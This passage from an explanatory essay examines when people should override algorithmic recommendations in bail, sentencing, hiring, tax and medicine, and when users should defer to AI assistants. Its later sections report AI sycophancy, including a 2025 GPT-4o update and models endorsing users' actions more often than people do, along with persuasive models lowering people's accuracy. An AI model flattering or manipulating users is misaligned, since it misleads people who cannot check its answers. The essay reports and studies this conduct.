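The weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted risk particularly well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors in their reports, which did predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better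 judges showed no such change.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug or alcohol problems, and ability to pay, and less weight to race. They were also more likely to release people on conditions such as supervision or drug treatment, while the others relied more on money bail. Supervision or treatment might itself prevent misconduct, so some of the better judges' success may come from choosing helpful conditions rather than from predicting risk more accurately.

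### Whether a record can earn discretion

If a court could identify its best judges, it could let them override the algorithm freely and restrict the rest. Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' performance lasts by comparing the first and second halves of each judge's cases. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 after allowing for chance. Judges whose first-half cases predicted they would be one percentage point worse than the algorithm were on average 0.69 points worse in the second half.

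Past performance is therefore informative, but the researchers warn that most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on. Suppose the true misconduct rate among defendants a judge releases is 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's. Even if the court knew the algorithm's rate exactly, it would need outcomes for about 4,000 released defendants to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The average judge in the study released about 500 people in three and a half years.

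A court could more realistically use judges' records to decide whose overrides need a second opinion, because misclassifying a judge would do less harm there. Angelova and colleagues also suggest teaching judges which extra facts matter, giving them feedback on the people they release, and adding the useful facts to the algorithm.

### How a recommendation changes the cost of blame

People may also follow or override an AI because of who will take the blame for a mistake. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a change in Kentucky that separates the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction.

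Officials there scored defendants from 0 to 24 and described the risk to judges as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, which meant a score below 14. The scoring stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason over the telephone, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Release without money bail, initially 31% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, an increase of about 50%. Some of this increase may be due to the prediction, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional.

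To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 points more likely to be released without money bail. The gap had already been 6.5 points before the law, because the risk label changed at that score and defendants just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both factors remained after the law, so the recommendation seems to have added the other 6.2 points. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, which is a 30% to 40% increase on the 16% release rate just above the cut-off.

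Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lets a judge share the blame. In the bail study's terms, a judge jails someone when the risk *p* is greater than *a*/*b*, where *a* is the harm from jailing and *b* is the harm from a release that goes wrong, now including public criticism of the judge. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the judge will jail anyone with a risk above 25%. If a recommendation to release reduces *b* to 2.5, the threshold rises to 40%, although nobody's predicted risk has changed.

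The data do not measure blame directly. Judges may instead have wanted to do what the legislature asked, or have found it easier to accept the default. But the results are hard to explain if a recommendation only conveys information. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even among people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero, and judges could easily see that these people were low-risk.

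Elections provide further evidence about blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A fall in overrides therefore does not prove that decisions have improved.

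Changing the recommendation may also affect the final outcome less than it affects the decision. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms using risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's result, since a defendant who would have paid bail goes free whether or not the judge requires it.

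Kentucky also tried leaving judges out of some decisions. In a separate paper, Albright (2025) studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. It cut total time in detention by 43% and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points, with no statistically significant effect on new arrests. For each additional missed appearance, defendants as a group spent 26 fewer days in jail. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how harmful a missed appearance is compared with a day in jail.

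### Overrides that serve another goal

An override can look like a prediction mistake when the person is pursuing a goal the algorithm does not measure. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

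According to the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper, judges diverted fewer than half of the people convicted of nonviolent felonies whom the algorithm recommended diverting from prison or jail. They were also lenient towards young defendants with high scores, in line with a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. Using the scores raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older people's. Simulations suggest that full compliance with the algorithm would have raised it by 15 points.

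An audit that counted only reoffending would treat this leniency as error. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research, including the bail study, may have overestimated judges' mistakes because the judges had similar motives. This objection is stronger for sentencing, which has several legitimate aims, than for bail. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm among both younger and older defendants, so a preference for releasing young people can't explain much of their result.

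In hiring, too, people who overrule a machine more often seem to do worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. An earlier version reports that the test, introduced across 131 locations, increased the time new workers stayed by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires.

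Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes. But they measured the quality of a hire by how long the worker stayed, and a manager might reasonably prefer someone who works well and leaves early. They also compared managers with each other, so the result does not show that every exception was a mistake.

### When discretion adds accuracy

The better bail judges are the clearest example of professionals whose overrides seem to improve on an algorithm. The medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed include other examples, such as the one on spinal X-rays. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game, people had an advantage because they knew each applicant's role.

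Tax inspectors in Senegal may also know things that an algorithm does not. In Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues' *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, inspectors chose half of the country's annual audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits were 18 percentage points less likely to take place, detected 89% less evasion and were less cost-effective than the inspectors' audits.

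The size of the inspectors' advantage is uncertain. An earlier abstract on a page for a talk by Brockmeyer says that the two kinds of audit detected similar amounts of evasion, and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff. It also says that recorded differences between the cases can't explain why fewer of the algorithm's audits took place. Inspectors may have known which businesses they could audit. But if they also carried out the algorithm's audits, they may have put less effort into cases they had not chosen.

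In Senegal's capital, by contrast, property tax valuations were more accurate when they were fully rule-based than when they combined rules with officials' judgement. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared different mixtures of human and algorithmic valuation with benchmark values from professional assessors. The researchers attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with taxpayers. Letting staff override an algorithm is therefore of little use when they have no useful extra information, even if they are honest.

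### Four rules for overrides

An organiser can choose between four rules, or combine them:

| Rule | Information it lets in | Main weakness | What to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | Anything the person knows | Old errors return without explanation | Each person's results against the AI's at the same rate of "yes" decisions |
| Written reason | Anything the person can explain | People can give vague reasons | Results for each reason |
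| Listed facts only | Facts already known to matter | Excludes rare or unexpected facts | Whether the fact was true and people applied it consistently |
| Earned by record | Anything that people with good records know | Needs many cases per person | Whether good results continue |

None of the studies above tested these rules against each other, so the choice depends on indirect evidence. Free override is easiest to justify where outcomes appear quickly and people are right more often than the AI when they disagree. An auditor can then count correct and mistaken overrides.

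A simple count of mistakes is misleading when some decisions can't be checked against an outcome. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a bail judge's mistake is visible only when the judge is lenient. The same is true of a loan officer. Someone judged on visible mistakes can therefore improve their record by refusing more people. To correct for this, a lender could approve a small random sample of the loans that the AI recommends but officers want to refuse. A court can compare strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did.

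Requiring a reason for an override helps only if someone can check the reason. A judge might write "starts a new job on Monday, confirmed by the employer", which is a checkable fact, but "flight risk" only repeats the judge's conclusion. The person should record the reason before the outcome is known, and say whether they disagree with the AI's prediction or with its goal. If they disagree with the goal, managers can discuss this openly and change the AI's threshold if they agree with the person.

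These invented results are for loans that officers approved after an AI recommended refusal. The lender breaks even if 90% of borrowers repay.

| Officer's reason | Loans | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| New job, confirmed by employer | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| Long-standing customer | 70 | 60 (86%) |
| "Good character" | 50 | 39 (78%) |
| All overrides | 200 | 175 (88%) |

The overrides lost money overall, but the lender should not ban them all. A confirmed new job looks like a good reason to override, although a group of borrowers with a true repayment rate of 90% would do at least this well about 9% of the time. "Good character" looks like a bad reason, because such a group would do this badly only about 1% of the time. The lender should test both conclusions on new loans.

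A reason that passes can go on a list of permitted facts. The auditor should then check a sample of overrides against documents and look for cases where the fact was present but the person did not override. If staff use the fact for some customers and ignore it for others, the list may be hiding favouritism. In slides on the Kentucky study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. An audit should therefore compare override rates across groups at each score.

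Once a listed fact has proved reliable and staff record it routinely, the designer can add it to the AI's inputs, so people no longer need to override the AI because of it. But no list can anticipate every unusual fact that would justify an override, so the list needs an exception for unlisted facts that make the person practically certain, like the exception in Peng and colleagues' theorem. Such cases should be rare enough for a second person to check each one.

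In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the organisation that prepared the judges' reports already restricted overrides. Its officers could recommend overriding the algorithm only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, almost always in favour of jail. Requiring approval may limit the number of overrides, but it doesn't make them balanced, so an auditor should count overrides towards jail and towards release separately.

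Letting people earn discretion through their track record suits work with many similar cases and reliable outcomes, such as reading scans. The organiser should use results from one period to decide who qualifies and results from the next to measure the benefit, because the people with the best scores will usually have had some good luck. Staff who don't qualify can still record when they would have overridden the AI. If the right answer later becomes known whatever the decision was, as often happens with scans, staff can use these notes to earn discretion without putting anyone at risk. The notes would be of little use in bail cases where the judge wanted to release someone the algorithm jailed, because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released.

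## AI assistants and a user's weak areas: the case for deference and its limits

A court or a clinic can write a rule for who decides which cases, but most people who consult an AI have no such rule. They ask a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, about a tax bill or a rash and then decide what to do with the answer. Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, so one might have evidence that a particular user is often wrong about a subject such as drug interactions. It could ignore that evidence, mention it, or press the user to accept its answer.

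### Raz's argument for deference

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of justified deference in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is justified if a person who follows it will act better on the reasons they already have than they would by weighing those reasons themselves. Raz was writing about law and government, but the test applies to any adviser. For example, a patient who already wants to avoid a dangerous combination of drugs will probably succeed more often by following a pharmacist's advice than by reading the leaflets.

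Authority of this kind varies by person and topic, which makes it very close to selective deferral. Raz notes that a government might have authority on drug safety over most people but not over an expert pharmacologist.

Raz also argues that the authority's judgement should replace the person's own, not just count as one more consideration. Suppose a person is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions in a weak area, an assistant is right on 80, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 44 questions, and the assistant is right on 32 of those. If the person overrules it on 11 of the 44 with no sense of who is right, they will gain about 3 correct answers and lose about 8, which leaves them with about 75 instead of the 80 they would get by always deferring.

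Someone who defers can still reject a clear mistake. Raz gives the example of a long sum in which only one number has a decimal fraction. Anyone can see that a whole-number total is wrong without redoing the sum, but a total that is out by thousands may look fine. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people who set aside their own reasons have no way to recognise an absurd or malicious instruction. Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and large ones only partly answers this objection, because people will recognise fewer clear mistakes in areas where they are weak.

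The argument for deference applies to an AI assistant only if somebody knows how well both the user and the assistant have done on past questions in the area. The new question must be of the same kind as those, and the assistant must serve the aims the user already has.

### What an assistant knows about its user

An assistant's memory is a poor substitute for a scored record of the kind needed to establish a weak area. It contains only what the user typed, and users seldom come back to report how a decision turned out. People also tend to ask about the questions they find hard. In this invented example, the user faces 100 tax questions and asks the assistant about 40 of them:

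| Questions | User right | Assistant right |
|---|---|---|
| 40 the user asks about | 20 | 34 |
| 60 the user answers alone | 57 | 51 |
| All 100 | 77 | 85 |

From its memory, the assistant would estimate the user's accuracy at 50%, but the true figure is 77%. The user would score 85% by deferring on everything and 91% by deferring only on the questions they ask about. The remembered mistakes are a reason to defer on the sort of question this user brings to the assistant, but not on tax in general. The user in this example is unusually good at telling which questions are hard.

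The assistant's half of the record can go out of date when the company replaces the model. Ferrario and colleagues treat a team's past success as evidence that its method is reliable, but they define the method as a specific combination of task, way of consulting the AI and AI system. They add that researchers understand little about whether such success lasts as the system is updated or as people learn. A user can partly deal with this by testing each new model on old questions with known answers.

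### Good answers that don't reach the user

An assistant may also have an excellent record on questions that resemble the user's but are actually different. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, then said what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

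| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out details the model needed and did not always follow its correct suggestions.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also imagining symptoms, and real patients may describe their own more fully. But the gap is so large that a model's score on written cases is weak evidence for deferring to it in conversation. The relevant evidence is how often its advice is right when this user describes the problem in their own words.

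Nobody told these participants to accept the model's answers, so the trial tested ordinary advice rather than deference. Accepting every answer would have prevented some errors, but not those caused by facts missing from what the model was given.

### Whose aims the assistant serves

Like a pharmacist who may earn more by selling a particular drug, an AI company has interests of its own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, states that Claude is central to the company's commercial success. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that the constitution avoids hard questions about conflicts between Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic and its commitment to being a source people can trust.

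An assistant may also aim for the user's approval, which is a less obvious problem. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's published rules prohibited this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. A sycophantic assistant will tend to agree with a user's mistakes, and the user is least likely to notice this in a weak area.

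The best reply to the objection about commercial bias is that people sensibly defer to surgeons and mechanics who profit from their own advice. Raz's test is whether following the adviser works better than not following, and an adviser with mixed motives can pass it. If users can see the outcomes, a biased adviser's record will look worse and they can take that into account. The reply is much weaker where nobody checks the outcomes. Users have more reason to defer to an AI assistant on whether two drugs interact than on which AI subscription to buy.

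### Values and responsibility

Many of the questions people bring to an assistant have no correct answer. Whether to have a risky operation depends partly on how likely each result is and partly on how much the patient minds it, just as a bail decision depends on both a prediction and the value placed on each outcome. Raz made this limit explicit in his 2006 article *The Problem of Authority*, arguing that authority is justified only on matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself.

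A patient can accept an AI assistant's estimate of the chance of a complication and still decide for themselves whether the treatment is worth the risk. This works well when the possible results are few and familiar. It works less well when the assistant also chooses which results to mention, because leaving out a result such as three months of fatigue partly makes the decision for the patient.

Dividing a moral question may not be enough. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that someone who takes a moral view on trust may have the right answer without understanding why it is right, and that this understanding matters in itself. Her objection holds even if the adviser has a better record.

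Deference can also blur responsibility. The Kentucky bail reform suggests that people decide differently once they can share the blame with a recommendation. One reply is that people can be held to account for the decision to defer. Doctors rely on laboratory results they could not reproduce, and they answer for using a laboratory with a poor record. By the same standard, an accountant who follows an assistant should be able to show why its judgement on that kind of question was better than their own.

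The case for deference doesn't settle who pays when the advice is wrong. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Because that case concerned a company's own chatbot and its own customer, it is a poor guide to cases where a professional consults a general assistant and passes a mistake on to a client.

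### When everyone asks the same system

Deference that benefits each person can still harm people as a group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate recruiter. They prove that under some conditions each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used recruiters. When both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second must choose from what is left of the same ranking, without the new information a separate ranking would have added.

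The result applies when people compete for the same thing, such as a job candidate or a flat. People asking about their own symptoms take nothing from each other, and the danger is instead that they all make the same mistake at once.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a series of yes-or-no questions. Alone, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. An assistant is right 90% of the time. If everyone defers to it, the average number of people who are wrong on a question falls from 200 to 100. But on one question in ten, all 1,000 are wrong. Without the assistant, the majority would almost always have been right.

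Using several companies' assistants helps less than one might hope, because their models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Selective deferral reduces the problem if people have different weak areas. If one person in ten defers on any given topic, the other nine still form their own views and can notice when the assistant is wrong. But many people share the same weak areas, such as statistics and tax law. The few who are good at these subjects should therefore keep forming their own judgement before consulting the assistant, even if it is slightly more accurate than they are.

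### Skills that fade

The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot polyps. The centres then used AI in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

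| Examinations | Number | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Doctors who get used to the software's markers may search less carefully without them.

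This may not explain the whole fall. The study was observational, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Detection with AI was also lower than it had been before AI arrived, although randomised trials usually find that such software increases detection. This suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

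Later randomised evidence is about learning a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster at the work. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write their code, but they chose how to use it, so this comparison was not randomised.

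The assistant's design can also affect how much a user learns. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chat assistant solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave teacher-prepared hints largely removed this harm.

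A person has less skill to lose in a weak area, so fading skills are a weaker objection to selective deferral than to using AI for everything. The larger loss is the chance to improve, which may be acceptable for a skill the person will never need on their own. Someone who must check the assistant's work, or manage when it is unavailable, should regularly answer a share of low-stakes cases before looking at the AI's answer. This also keeps their record up to date.

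### What the developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules relevant to these questions. In Anthropic's, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix some code, it may voice its concerns but should then do as the user wishes. It should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic.

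Askell and colleagues distinguish reliance that a person would endorse on reflection from reliance that they wouldn't. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. The constitution also compares trust in AI with trust in a doctor or an encyclopedia, which is healthy if the source is reliable and the trust depends on that reliability. Raz's test has much the same structure. The honesty standard that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* includes being calibrated about uncertainty.

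OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance for models that must use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the new version includes a model being truthful about its uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already listed expressing uncertainty as a way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes.

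In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, such as likely regret over an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

OpenAI's new rules on memory are just as relevant. According to KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should not use or mention something merely because it remembers it, and should consider whether the information is out of date or easy to misread. It should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred, and answer fully and accurately if the user asks how it used the context. What suits a private reply may also be out of place in a message to others.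 An assistant that followed these rules would not treat one mistake as a lasting weakness, or mention a weakness in an email it was drafting to the user's manager.

These are statements of intent, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow them. *SpecEval* tested 16 models against their developers' published rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and reported compliance gaps of up to 20%.

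Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the AI could undermine a user's own judgement. Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and to distort their actions in about one in 6,000. Milder forms were much more common. At the time, users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others, so a company can't rely on satisfaction scores to find them. The analysis used an AI to classify the conversations, and it measured potential for harm rather than actual harm.

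### How users judge a fluent answer

A calibrated model is of little use to people who can't tell when it is unsure. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. When the answers came with the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence was a useful guide to which were right.

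Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. This is especially dangerous in a weak area, where the user can't easily check the content and may judge it by how thorough it looks.

The researchers then changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. People's estimates moved closer to the models' real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the participants were judging the AI's answers, not choosing between those answers and their own. The evidence is mixed on whether displaying confidence leads to better decisions.

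### Three ways to respond to a user with a poor record

An assistant that has evidence that a user is weak in an area can answer as usual, mention the evidence along with its own confidence, or urge the user to defer. The invented figures below use the earlier example, in which the assistant is right on 80 of 100 questions and the user on 60. The last column shows what would happen if the assistant had misread the evidence and these accuracies were reversed.

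| Response | User follows the assistant when it is right / wrong | Score in a real weak area | Score if the user is really the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as usual | 50% / 50% | 70 | 70 |
| Mentions record and confidence | 75% / 40% | 79 | 76 |
| Urges deference | 90% / 90% | 78 | 62 |

Urging works almost as well as informing when the assistant is right about the weakness, and does far more damage when it is wrong. But the middle row is based on the assumption that information makes people more selective about when to follow the assistant, and this assumption needs evidence. A false record could also mislead the user, which would lower the 76.

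Answering as usual has the most evidence behind it, because nearly every experiment on AI advice tests some version of it. On average, people with generative AI do better than people alone, but the medical trial shows that this can fail completely for the general public. In the logic-question experiment by He and colleagues, people who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer less often than others. A remembered record would be most useful to those users.

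*Who Should I Trust: AI or Myself?* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of mentioning a user's record. The researchers estimated how likely each person was to be right on a case from their decisions on similar ones, and compared this with the AI's confidence. They either showed people both figures or used the comparison to change how and when the AI's recommendation appeared. In an experiment with 293 people, these methods led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone. But the task was predicting people's incomes, and everyone had a recent, relevant record. A remark in a chat about mistakes made months ago might work less well, or annoy the user. He and colleagues' tutorial, which also showed people their own mistakes, had no significant overall effect.

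There is good evidence that urging changes people's answers. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while a language model or a paid human tried to persuade them of an answer. The model was more persuasive. It raised people's accuracy when it argued for correct answers and lowered it when it argued for incorrect ones, so the value of such persuasion depends on the assistant's judgement. In the photograph experiments by Fügener and colleagues, advice to delegate more often also changed behaviour much more than it improved accuracy.

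None of these studies compares all three responses, and none uses a general assistant with months of memory and scored outcomes. A trial could randomly assign each consenting user to one of the three and record the user's answers before and after the advice, including in areas where the user is strong.

Users who want firmer advice can ask for it in advance. Someone who knows from checking their past estimates that they underestimate how long building work takes could tell their assistant to challenge every new one. This removes much of the worry about paternalism, since the user has chosen the rule and can withdraw it. The user can also easily check whether the rule helps by writing down each estimate before the assistant replies, then comparing their own estimate and the assistant's with the date the work is finished.
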